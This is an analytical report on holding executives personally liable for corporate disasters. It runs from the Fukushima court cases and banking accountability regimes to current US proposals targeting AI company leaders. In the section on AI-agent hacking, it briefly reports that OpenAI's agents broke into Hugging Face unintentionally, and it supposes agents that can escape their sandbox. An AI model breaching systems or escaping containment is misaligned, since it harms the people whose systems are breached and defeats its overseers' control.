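On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut the power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. Japanese courts have spent more than a decade deciding whether the leaders of TEPCO, the plant's operator, should have expected a wave that high.

In July 2002 a government earthquake-research body published an assessment suggesting that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. TEPCO's engineers later calculated what such an earthquake would do to the plant. On 10 June 2008 they told Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, that the water could reach 15.7 metres above the local reference level at the southern end of the site. The first four reactors stood on ground 10 metres above that level.

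The Tokyo High Court's judgment in the shareholders' case, published by the Courts of Japan, describes the meeting, which lasted more than an hour and a half. Everyone was surprised by the number. The engineers wanted approval for countermeasures, which might include a wall 10 metres high. Muto asked how reliable the calculation was. One engineer replied that the 2002 assessment gave no clear grounds for its view, but that nobody could rule that view out scientifically, and that TEPCO would need to accept it to pass the regulator's review. Muto asked for more information and did not decide whether to build anything. In July he decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the question first. The plant kept running, and the study was unfinished when the tsunami came.

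There was evidence on both sides. In a 2004 survey, seismologists gave an average weight of 60% to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and two other Japanese operators were already planning on that basis. But the research body itself had graded its confidence in the earthquake's location as C, or "somewhat low". The government's disaster-prevention office had tried to stop the assessment's publication, then accepted a warning in the preface instead. A third operator did not think it had to treat the assessment as settled.

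A 2004 study for TEPCO put the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at one of the reactors at slightly under 1 in 100,000 a year. If that estimate was right, and the damage is 13.3 trillion yen, the expected loss is about 130 million yen a year. That would justify some waterproofing but not closing the plant, which would cost far more. The High Court stressed that the study's method was still immature, and the 2002 assessment had only half the weight in the estimate. But the arithmetic helps explain why judges considering different precautions reached different verdicts.

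### The acquittals

Japanese prosecutors decided not to charge anyone, but a panel of ordinary citizens overruled them, as Japanese law allows, and court-appointed lawyers brought the case instead. They charged Muto, fellow former vice-president Ichiro Takekuro and former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata with professional negligence causing death and injury. According to *東電原発事故刑事控訴審* (Maeda, 2023), a commentary by a professor of criminal law, the case covered 13 people injured by the explosions and clean-up, and 44 patients and care-home residents who died after long and difficult evacuations.

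The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019. It reasoned that only shutting down the reactors would have reliably prevented the accident, and that a duty to do something so drastic required much stronger evidence of a coming tsunami. The High Court agreed in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, which ended the case against him. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the last appeals, finding that the 2002 assessment had not given the executives reason to recognise a realistic possibility of a tsunami above 10 metres.

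The only criminal trial to come out of the Fukushima disaster ended in the acquittal of the plant operator's former executives, according to TerraDaily's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025). Maeda (2025), in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, considers this outcome predictable under Japanese precedents on negligence. He had earlier described the case as borderline, pointing to the prosecutors' refusal to bring it.

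### The 13 trillion yen award and its reversal

Under Japan's channelling rules, evacuees could claim compensation from TEPCO but not from its executives. A group of 48 shareholders got around this by suing five former directors on TEPCO's behalf for the company's losses.

In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them, Katsumata, Takekuro, Muto and the former president Masataka Shimizu, to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen between them:

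| Cost to TEPCO | Trillion yen |
|---|---|
| Compensation for victims | 7.0834 |
| Decontamination and waste storage | 4.6226 |
| Decommissioning and contaminated water | 1.6150 |
| Total | 13.3210 |

The judges found the 2002 assessment reliable enough to act on. They thought TEPCO could have made the most important buildings watertight while it considered larger defences, and that this would probably have prevented the meltdowns. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the judges wrote that the four directors "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety". The fifth director had also neglected his duty, but only from about July 2010. By then it was probably too late to finish the work before the tsunami, so he owed no damages.

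On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court cancelled the award. It accepted that a nuclear operator must guard against even a remote chance of a severe accident, but held that a director is personally liable only if a tsunami was foreseeable enough to create a duty to act, judged by what people knew at the time. In deciding this, the court weighed the scale of a possible disaster against TEPCO's duty to supply electricity, since the company's two Fukushima plants generated the equivalent of about 23% of the power its customers used. It concluded that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025).

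The shareholders said they would appeal. In March 2026, *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* still gave the 2025 reversal as the latest ruling, and the Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled by the end of October. Meanwhile, TEPCO settled with 176 evacuees in August (nuclear-news, *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco*, 2026), and the Sendai High Court again ordered it to pay compensation in October (Caixin, *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手*, 2026). The evacuees did not have to prove that anyone could have foreseen the tsunami, because the operator is liable without fault. They have had no success against the government, which the Supreme Court cleared in 2022 by three votes to one.

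The district court had the better argument about what TEPCO should have done. A costlier precaution needs stronger evidence, and waterproofing a few rooms costs far less than turning off a fifth of a region's electricity. Muto's decision to commission a study was defensible, but waiting for the results did not justify leaving the plant unprotected. The district court's ruling is weaker on causation. The earthquake was far more powerful than the one in the 2008 calculation, and the water came over the eastern side of the site, where the engineers had predicted a height of only 9.3 metres. Watertight doors might have held, but nobody can be sure. A court judging an unprecedented AI accident would also have to decide what precautions the developer should have taken and whether they would have prevented the accident, as a later section discusses.

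The award of 13 trillion yen against four former TEPCO directors was largely symbolic, since they could never pay it. After Katsumata died, most of his heirs renounced their inheritance, and one accepted it on terms that limited liability for his debts to the assets he left. TEPCO, which stood to receive the money, supported the directors in court.

Japanese shareholders can also sue before an accident. Shareholders in Hokuriku Electric asked a court to stop the company's directors from restarting the Shika plant, arguing that the restart would breach the directors' duties and risk irreparable harm to the company. The court refused, according to the judgment on the Courts of Japan website. Public pressure sometimes works faster than a lawsuit. In September 2026, two top executives of a Japanese nuclear operator resigned over tampering with earthquake data, according to Hindustan Times' *Two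 top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026).

### Grades in front of other chief executives

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, because they had realised that one company's accident could close everyone's plants. The Price-Anderson Act strengthens this shared interest by requiring all the utilities to contribute to compensation after a large accident.

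About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people work for a couple of weeks and then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO discusses the result with the company's chief executive. At an annual meeting, the chief executives also learn how their plants compare, so those whose plants have done badly must face competitors who know it. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves, also takes INPO's grades into account when setting premiums.

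INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant, but it can take its complaints above a chief executive. It complained about Peach Bottom's management for years before the NRC shut the plant. In January 1988 it sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing assessment that blamed the company's leaders. Within weeks the president resigned and the chairman brought forward his retirement. Later that year the NRC proposed fines for the operators totalling at most $33,000.

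This kind of pressure avoids most of the problems that defeated the TEPCO cases. Reviewers do not have to prove what an executive knew or that a particular disaster was foreseeable, and they can act before anything goes wrong. But INPO keeps its grades confidential, so the public can't tell whether it is too lenient with its members. Its reviews also failed to stop the corrosion at Davis-Besse, which had been growing for years. And the NRC backs up the peer pressure, because a chief executive who ignores INPO knows that the NRC may step in next and has the power to shut the plant.

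## Do these regimes change how executives behave?

Executives seem to take fewer risks when a failure would cost them their savings. The best evidence comes from nineteenth-century bankers, some of whom stood to lose more than others if their bank collapsed. The evidence is weaker for most modern regimes, which require a regulator or prosecutor to prove first that the executive deserves a penalty. People who work under these regimes report clearer records and more careful decisions. Few researchers have checked whether companies take less risk as a result, and hardly any have checked whether the public is safer.

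One of these effects can occur without the others. A banker who fears personal liability might turn down a risky loan, or approve it and file a long memo explaining why. The memo improves the bank's records but doesn't reduce the risk. If the banker turns down the loan and a rival bank makes it, the financial system is no safer.

### The married bankers of New England

Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Under the traditional law of marriage, a husband controlled most of his wife's property, and his creditors could take it. During the nineteenth century, states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. These laws reduced the liability of bankers who married afterwards, but not of those who had already married.

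Suppose two bankers each own $10,000 and each marry a woman who owns $10,000, one before the law changes and the other after. Creditors can take $20,000 from the first household but only $10,000 from the second. Bankers had good reason to worry about creditors because, when a national bank failed in this period, its shareholders could owe up to the face value of their shares on top of what they had already invested.

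A change in the law reduced the personal liability of bankers who married after it. Compared with banks whose managers had married earlier, their banks borrowed more relative to capital, were slower to recognise losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. The banks also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

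This is unusually good evidence because few people decide when to marry based on their liability to creditors, and because it comes from what happened to the banks rather than from bankers' opinions. Bankers who married later were probably younger, but age alone is unlikely to explain why the effects were larger where liability had fallen further.

However, a banker's liability in the 1870s was very different from an executive's today. Creditors did not have to prove that the banker had been careless, and no insurer sold D&O cover. The banker's household wealth was also significant relative to the losses of a small local bank, whereas the AI chief executive in the earlier invented example had $2bn to lose and could cause $1tn of harm. So the study shows that liability works when it is automatic, uninsured and large relative to the possible losses, and most modern regimes have none of these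 features.

### Risk-taking under modern rules

No comparable study appears to exist for the UK's senior managers regime. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banks and concluded that banks had become more cautious about risk, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. But the managers were describing their own caution, and UK Finance represents their industry. A better test would compare UK banks' loans and losses with those of similar banks abroad, though the results would still be hard to interpret because UK regulators were also making banks hold more capital in these years.

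Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010) found that several measures of risk-taking, including research spending, fell at US public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act compared with British and Canadian ones. Requiring executives to certify company accounts was only one part of the act, so the study can't show how much difference certification made. It also isn't obvious that the fall was good, because Congress wanted to stop false accounts, and spending less on research doesn't make a company's accounts more accurate.

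Other studies looked at the signature itself. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that investors hardly reacted to whether a company's executives had certified. Hirtle (2006) studied only bank holding companies and found that their share prices rose when their executives certified. Investors may have learned more from a banker's signature because a bank's loans are hard for outsiders to judge. Neither study shows whether the executives behaved differently afterwards.

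### Better records and more careful decisions

The evidence that record-keeping improves is stronger. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) surveyed a sample of 140 banks and insurers and interviewed managers, advisers and PRA supervisors. Among respondents to the survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms thought the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. Some firms gave examples, such as proper handovers between executives and clearer responsibilities for the board.

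Few firms would tell their regulator that its main reform had failed, and the PRA advised caution in interpreting their answers. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* adds that the sample covered less than 10% of the 1,500 regulated institutions. The evaluation also cites a more independent survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, which asked bank staff whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose modestly, from 58% in 2016, the year the regime began, to 66% in 2019, but the mix of staff surveyed had also changed.

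Hickman and Brener (2025), in *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, interviewed people who had implemented the regime or worked under it. The interviewees all seemed to agree that documentation and accountability had improved, but were divided about whether culture and professionalism had. They also recalled that firms had worked extremely hard on the regime in 2016 and that regulators had since turned to other things.

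Australia introduced a similar regime for bank executives in 2018, which the Financial Accountability Regime later replaced. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) combined a survey with 41 interviews of accountable executives and the people who reported to them at 15 organisations. It found that executives felt more accountable and thought through their decisions more carefully.

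Some of the changes went beyond paperwork. *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) reports that managers consulted their risk and compliance staff more, and that committees were less prone to groupthink because members knew that individuals would answer for the result. After a money-laundering scandal at Westpac in 2019, other banks reviewed their controls and spent more on them. But Australian banks were going through a series of scandals and a public inquiry at the time, which would have worried executives under any rules. Canestrari-Soh warns that the effect could fade as people forget those scandals.

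Executives can also comply with a rule and shift the bad behaviour elsewhere. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) studied how US companies manipulated their earnings before and after Sarbanes-Oxley. Adjusting accounting estimates, for instance by assuming that fewer customers will default, became less common after the act, but companies more often changed the business itself, for instance by cutting useful spending or offering discounts late in the year to bring sales forward. Such changes don't make the accounts false, so an executive can certify them honestly, but they may harm the company more than an optimistic estimate would.

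### Is anyone safer?

None of these studies of modern regimes measured harm to the public. The closest research concerns corporate crime in general. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) gathered published and unpublished studies of legal and administrative measures against it. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later meta-analysis, pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies. It compared laws, punitive sanctions and regulatory policy (including inspections), and also examined combinations of them.

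Of the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and even that result varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures did better, so Schell-Busey and colleagues recommended something close to "responsive regulation", in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves to harsher measures if a company doesn't cooperate.

This is discouraging for anyone who wants to rely on punishment alone, but failing to find a significant effect doesn't prove that there isn't one, especially when the studies cover very different offences. In *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), Braithwaite, who developed responsive regulation, praised the team for finding so many useful studies but noted that the studies were too limited for most of the tests. In 2020 the team published a plan for an updated review.

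Rare disasters are even harder to study. If a nuclear plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a new liability rule halves it, the chance of ten years without an accident rises from about 90% to 95%. The plant would probably have no accident in that time with or without the rule. Researchers could detect the difference only by studying hundreds of plants, or by measuring something more frequent, such as failed inspections. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than banks, so accident statistics are unlikely to show whether personal liability makes these developers safer.

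### Why the chance of a penalty may matter more than its size

A 10% chance of losing £100,000 probably deters more people than a 1% chance of losing £1m, although the expected loss is the same. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on ordinary crime in 2013 and found that the risk of being caught deters offenders more than a longer sentence does. The evidence for executives is much thinner, but there is good reason to expect the same pattern, because much of the damage to an executive comes from being found at fault, whatever the penalty.

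Suppose, using invented numbers, that an executive would lose £2m in future earnings after any public finding of misconduct and would also have to pay a £200,000 fine.

| | Chance of a finding | Cost to the executive | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | £2.2m | £22,000 |
| Regulator doubles the fine | 1% | £2.4m | £24,000 |
| Regulator doubles the chance of a finding | 2% | £2.2m | £44,000 |
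| Company pays the fine | 1% | £2m | £20,000 |

Doubling the chance of a finding adds £22,000 to the expected cost, compared with £2,000 for doubling the fine. The difference would be smaller for someone who kept their job after the finding, as Jes Staley did in 2018.

Ryder, Johnson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Review of the senior managers & certification regime* that deterrence requires a penalty to be likely, quick and severe, and that the UK regime fails on all three. According to their figures, the FCA opened 71 investigations into senior managers between 2016 and 2022 and closed only 24. It fined 28 individuals in the year to spring 2014 but only three in the year to spring 2022. The regime's design can't explain all of that decline, since the number had already fallen to 17 in the year before the regime took effect.

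The PRA is a smaller enforcer. It opened investigations into 26 people between January 2016 and late 2020, mostly over conduct that predated the regime. The firms it supervised had about 7,850 senior management posts, so it opened roughly one investigation a year for every 1,500 posts.

Few cases could also mean that managers are behaving well. Hickman (2023) feared that regulators were wasting a potentially effective regime, but also asked whether it had worked by preventing misconduct. She pointed out that regulators have a financial reason to pursue companies instead, because companies have more money and are less likely to take it personally. We can't tell from the number of cases which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many managers broke the rules without being caught.

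In their later interviews, Hickman and Brener found that the lack of enforcement mattered little to their interviewees, except as a signal. This is probably because UK senior managers face frequent, mild consequences long before an investigation. In a 2019 survey, about 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. After important meetings, supervisors increasingly ask the firm to name the senior manager who will fix a problem, and that manager can expect questions about it later.

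Pay cuts are also more common than fines. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents that led them to cut the bonus of someone responsible. But the PRA had introduced its bonus rules before the senior managers regime, and it found no clear sign that the regime had led to more or larger cuts.

Ryder and colleagues want the FCA to impose more sanctions. They point to the UK's competition regulator, which disqualified 29 company directors over illegal cartels between December 2016 and May 2023. They're probably right that a regime needs an occasional visible case, since executives take supervisors' questions less seriously if they stop expecting consequences. But very large penalties for one or two executives a decade would change behavior less than reliable, moderate penalties for many. By this standard, the SEC's record on false certifications and the OCC's in its last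 Wells Fargo cases are both poor.

### What insurance takes away

Indemnification and D&O insurance protect an executive only from the part of the penalty they cover. In the table, the company's promise to pay the fine makes little difference because most of the cost to the executive is lost earnings. But many cases settle without any ban or admission of fault. The only penalty is then money, and if an insurer pays it, the executive has almost nothing to fear.

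Insurers usually pay damages and settlements for directors, as they did for Boeing's. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) searched 25 years of US cases and found 13 in which outside directors, meaning those who were not also company executives, had paid out of their own pockets. Enron and WorldCom were among them, so directors generally lost their own money only after a major corporate collapse.

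Insurance also seems to affect executives' decisions. Lin, Officer and Zou (2011) studied takeovers by Canadian companies, which have to disclose their directors' and officers' (D&O) liability insurance. Companies with more cover tended to pay more for the businesses they bought, and investors reacted worse to their deals. This suggests that well-insured executives were less careful with shareholders' money, though executives who were planning aggressive deals may have bought more insurance.

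An insurer could replace the lost deterrence by inspecting the company and charging more if its controls were poor. Nuclear insurers do some of this by using INPO's grades to set premiums. But Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the D&O insurance business and concluded that its insurers did very little to monitor the companies they covered.

Lawmakers and regulators can instead forbid insurance cover, as they have for FCA fines, OCC fines and the newer SEC clawback. But insurers may still pay for the executive's lawyers, which is fair to an innocent executive but also helps a guilty one outlast the regulator. The bans also apply only to specific penalties, so an insurer can still pay a settlement in a shareholders' lawsuit.

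### Would good people refuse the job?

The most common warning about personal liability is that it will drive away capable executives. When the UK regime started in March 2016, lawyers and compliance experts reported that some bankers were avoiding senior roles or playing down their importance, according to Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in*.

The fear that these regimes would make recruitment harder seems to have faded. Most firms told the PRA in 2020 that they could still recruit the people they needed. Interviewees in *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) generally thought the regime had little effect on recruitment, although it could put off some candidates for part-time board seats. They complained more about how long regulators took to approve people. Canestrari-Soh found little evidence of recruitment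 problems in Australia either.

Both studies interviewed people who took these jobs or stayed in them, so anyone who refused would not have been in the sample. The PRA had too little data to tell whether the regime discouraged outsiders from applying. Some firms did report difficulty hiring people from information technology and digital services, partly because such people were in demand everywhere and partly because they weren't used to the regime. This matters for AI developers, which recruit from the same group.

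The evaluation also raised the possibility that a firm wanting quick approval might replace a departing manager with someone from the same background, so the regime could make senior teams more alike without leaving any post empty.

A related objection is that executives will demand higher pay for the extra risk. Hickman and Brener's interviewees did not support reports that candidates were asking for such "danger money". A higher salary would not necessarily defeat the law's purpose anyway. As in Polinsky and Shavell's example, the raise is the same whether or not the person takes care, while a fine is much more likely if they are careless. A larger share of the profits is more worrying, because it rewards the executive for taking the risk the law is meant to discourage.

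### Paperwork and scapegoats

Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees described managers becoming defensive, calling in lawyers and avoiding risk. In Australia, the most common complaint was the work of documenting that executives had taken reasonable steps. The legal test creates this burden. Managers want written proof that they acted reasonably in case a regulator asks, whether or not writing it improves the decision.

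But managers can keep records and still make decisions. Canestrari-Soh's interviewees complained about the paperwork, but they also reported that decisions got made and problems got solved because a particular person now had to deal with them. A useful record shows what the manager knew, what they decided and what happened next. If a firm's file contains only legal advice and minutes noting that the board "considered" a risk, the critics are probably right that paperwork has replaced decisions there.

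Fear of liability can also make records less informative. UK firms must exchange references about a candidate's past conduct, so that people with bad records can't move to another bank unnoticed. Most firms found these references good enough to use, but Hickman and Brener report that some employers write vague ones for fear that the former employee will sue. The PRA found firms nervous about hiring anyone with even one adverse comment, which makes a frank reference very damaging and gives managers a reason not to record mistakes.

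The last objection is that companies will blame someone more junior. In the Davis-Besse nuclear plant case, prosecutors charged nobody above an engineering manager, and the only person tried over the Boeing 737 MAX was a technical pilot. But neither case arose under a regime that made a named executive responsible for preventing the failure.

UK data offer a rough test of whether firms shift blame to lower ranks, since a bank or insurer must tell the regulators when it disciplines someone for breaking the conduct rules. In the regime's first four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers and 104 about the certified staff below them. There are many more certified staff, so the higher count doesn't show that firms shifted blame to them. If they outnumber senior managers by more than about seven to one, firms reported senior managers more often per head. The PRA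 thought the totals were suspiciously low for both groups, so firms may have been protecting staff at both levels.

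## What personal liability has been proposed for AI leaders?

Two bills before the US Congress could put the people who run AI companies in prison. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act expressly provides for sentences of up to 20 years for company decision-makers who recklessly break its rules. The AI Agent Accountability Act deals with hacking by AI agents. One of its two sponsors says it would also expose company leaders to prison, but it appears to rely on general criminal law to do so. Most of the other proposals would punish only the company. As of December 2026, neither chamber appears to have passed either bill, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

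California legislators once proposed requiring a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Florida's attorney general wants to extend the state's aiding-and-abetting law to AI developers.

| Proposal | What triggers liability | State of mind required | Personal penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | An AI agent hacks someone | For developers, knowing or having reason to know what the agent can do | Prison, if the executive took part in the offence | Announced October 2026, not passed |
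| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Building a banned or unapproved system | Recklessness | Up to 20 years | In committee |
| Florida attorney general's proposal | An AI system helps someone commit a crime | Unclear | That of the crime itself | Proposed September 2026 |
| California's SB 1047, early versions | A false certificate | Knowing that it is false | Prison for perjury | Perjury clause dropped, then bill vetoed, in 2024 |

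### Hacking by AI agents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently without anyone at OpenAI intending it, and the main US hacking law requires intentional access. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that having to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the use of hacking laws in such cases. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

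The next day Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill with a less drastic solution, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reports that the bill would make operators liable for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable, under both criminal and civil law, for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack.

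"Reason to know" is close to a negligence standard. A few days earlier, Hawley had described a standard that would be harder for prosecutors to meet. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote in the Washington Post that prosecutors could charge companies that know their agents are capable of crime and fail to create safeguards. The difference would matter little to a frontier developer. OpenAI, for example, ran ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might. The outcome of a trial would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

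The operator's offence is harder to interpret. In MeriTalk's summary, the agent is the one acting recklessly, but recklessness requires awareness, which the law doesn't recognise in software. In Hawley's own description, the user is the one acting recklessly, in deciding to deploy the agent. On that reading, a firm might be guilty if it gave an agent its passwords and left it unsupervised for a weekend, but not if it supervised the agent sensibly.

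The sponsors also describe the defendants differently. Murphy claims that the bill would force heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time", while Hawley wrote about making "the corporations" liable. MeriTalk mentions no separate offence for officers, and unless the bill contains one, a prosecutor would have to charge a chief executive under the ordinary rules on complicity. Federal law treats someone who helps or orders a crime as having committed it, but generally only if they intended the crime to happen.

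Suppose a chief executive reads that her company's agents can escape from their sandbox, refuses to pay for better isolation, and orders the test to continue. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that she took part in the company's offence, although courts disagree about whether anyone can be an accomplice to a crime of carelessness. A chief executive who never asked about the test would probably not be liable on that basis. The Park doctrine would cover both executives because both had the power to prevent the violation. Murphy's claim therefore seems to fit executives who made the bad decision themselves, but not those who merely ran the company.

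The maximum sentence is also uncertain. Under the existing hacking law, someone who intentionally breaks into a computer and recklessly causes serious damage can get up to five years in prison for a first offence. Hawley has said his legislation would increase criminal penalties.

The civil part of the bill could affect executives more directly. The US and state attorneys general could ask a court to block an operator or developer from committing hacking offences. In federal court, an injunction against a company also binds officers who know about it, so an executive who defied one could go to jail for contempt. As under Britain's Online Safety Act, the executive would have received a clear warning first.

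The bill would apply to far more companies than the frontier developers, since any business can operate an AI agent. Dickinson Wright warns that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause can determine which company pays for the damage but can't transfer the developer's criminal guilt to the customer.

### Twenty years for building superintelligence

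Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, want to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. After that, companies would need the department's approval to develop or release advanced models. Sanders announced the plan on 3 September, before releasing the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September.

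The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* gives a maximum prison term of 20 years for "persons" and compares it to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the offenders as certain company decision-makers, and individuals unconnected to a company, who recklessly violate the law. A prosecutor would therefore not need to show that a chief executive was certain she was building a forbidden system.

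Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves the company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The company's owners would lose their whole investment even if the system never hurt anyone.

The prison term doesn't depend on harm either, because the offence is developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing the system. A law that punishes the act itself has to define that act precisely, especially if the offence carries 20 years in prison.

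The sponsors have already changed their definition. According to MeriTalk, the September summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that this included models already on sale. The definition in the sponsors' announcement of the bill, which the Orlando Advocate reproduces in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance "across most domains" or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

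That is narrower, but there is still no accepted test for it, and a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it. The recklessness standard would protect an executive who had good reason to think her model fell below the threshold. The rules on approval would be much easier to apply, because a court can readily establish whether a company had permission to train a model, and an executive can check before starting.

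Some employees of the leading developers support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who was speaking for himself. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Congress where Republicans control both chambers and have struggled to agree on much milder rules.

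### Florida and the crime of helping

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, proposed on 8 September to apply the state's aiding-and-abetting law to companies that develop or deploy autonomous AI. That law treats anyone who counsels or helps a criminal as having committed the crime. Forkast, a trade publication, writes that liability would extend to owners, controllers, distributors and people who profit from the systems. Taken literally, that includes a chief executive, a cloud provider and a pension fund with shares in the developer.

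To be guilty of helping with a crime, a person must normally want it to succeed. If a chatbot explains to a user how to rob a shop, the developer's chief executive doesn't know that the user exists, let alone want the robbery to happen. To convict her, Florida would have to attribute the chatbot's words to her or stop requiring intent. Either would create a very broad new crime that depends on what strangers type into a chatbot rather than on how carefully she runs the company. The attorney general can't create such a crime alone, since only the legislature can change the statute.

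In the meantime, Uthmeier has used existing law to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, according to Dickinson Wright. His main claim is that OpenAI misled consumers about safety. He wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, and from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable. The suit will test whether a state can hold an AI chief executive to account without a new law, though an injunction would restrain Altman rather than make him pay for past harm.

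### A signature under penalty of perjury

California came closer than any other state to making an AI executive certify compliance with safety rules. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered the most expensive AI models. An early version would have required developers to send a yearly certificate of compliance to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer would have had to sign it under penalty of perjury. Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California.

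Some of what the officer had to certify was easy to check. For instance, before training began, the company had to be able to shut the model down completely and promptly. But a company could escape these duties by ruling out hazardous capabilities with "a reasonable margin for safety", and competent engineers could disagree about whether it had done so.

Critics warned that founders of AI companies could go to jail for misjudging a model. Wiener replied that an honest mistake would not be a crime, because perjury requires a deliberate lie. He was mostly right, but California law also treats an unqualified statement that the speaker doesn't know to be true as a known falsehood. An officer who signed without checking could therefore have been prosecuted, which section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley does not allow.

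In August 2024, before the legislature sent the bill to the governor, Wiener removed the new agency and the perjury clause, which had threatened executives with prison. The amended bill still required a signed statement of compliance, now addressed to California's attorney general, but a false one could lead only to civil penalties.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and he did not single out the requirement for an officer's signature. SB 53, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced the next year, became law without that requirement, so the personal duty was never tested.

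SB 1047's certification requirement was also narrower than that of Sarbanes-Oxley. The certificate covered compliance with the bill's own duties, and the chief technology officer could sign it, whereas section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive to take responsibility for internal controls.

### Essays for a broader rule

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that developers of AI that is at once highly capable, general and autonomous be strictly liable for any harm it causes. Their executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Weaker or more specialised systems would remain under ordinary liability law.

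Aguirre wants companies to build controllable tools instead of autonomous general systems, and his institute campaigns against superintelligence. His proposal is therefore meant to discourage a whole type of product as well as carelessness in making it. But the personal liability it proposes is moderate because it requires gross negligence, which is much worse than the ordinary negligence that can end a UK bank executive's career, and far worse than anything the Park doctrine requires.

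Giorgos Tsetis (2026), in the Fortune opinion article *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, calls for consequences for AI leaders who release systems they know to be seriously risky, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. He draws on his experience as co-founder of Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements. He writes that his legal responsibility for their safety kept him awake at night, and made him worry about risks that weren't on any checklist and ensure that problems reached him early.

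This is milder than the law he holds up as a model. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers supplements, so a prosecutor could have charged him under the Park doctrine for a contaminated batch he knew nothing about. Most of the conduct he wants to punish in AI involves knowledge, which prosecutors often can't prove.

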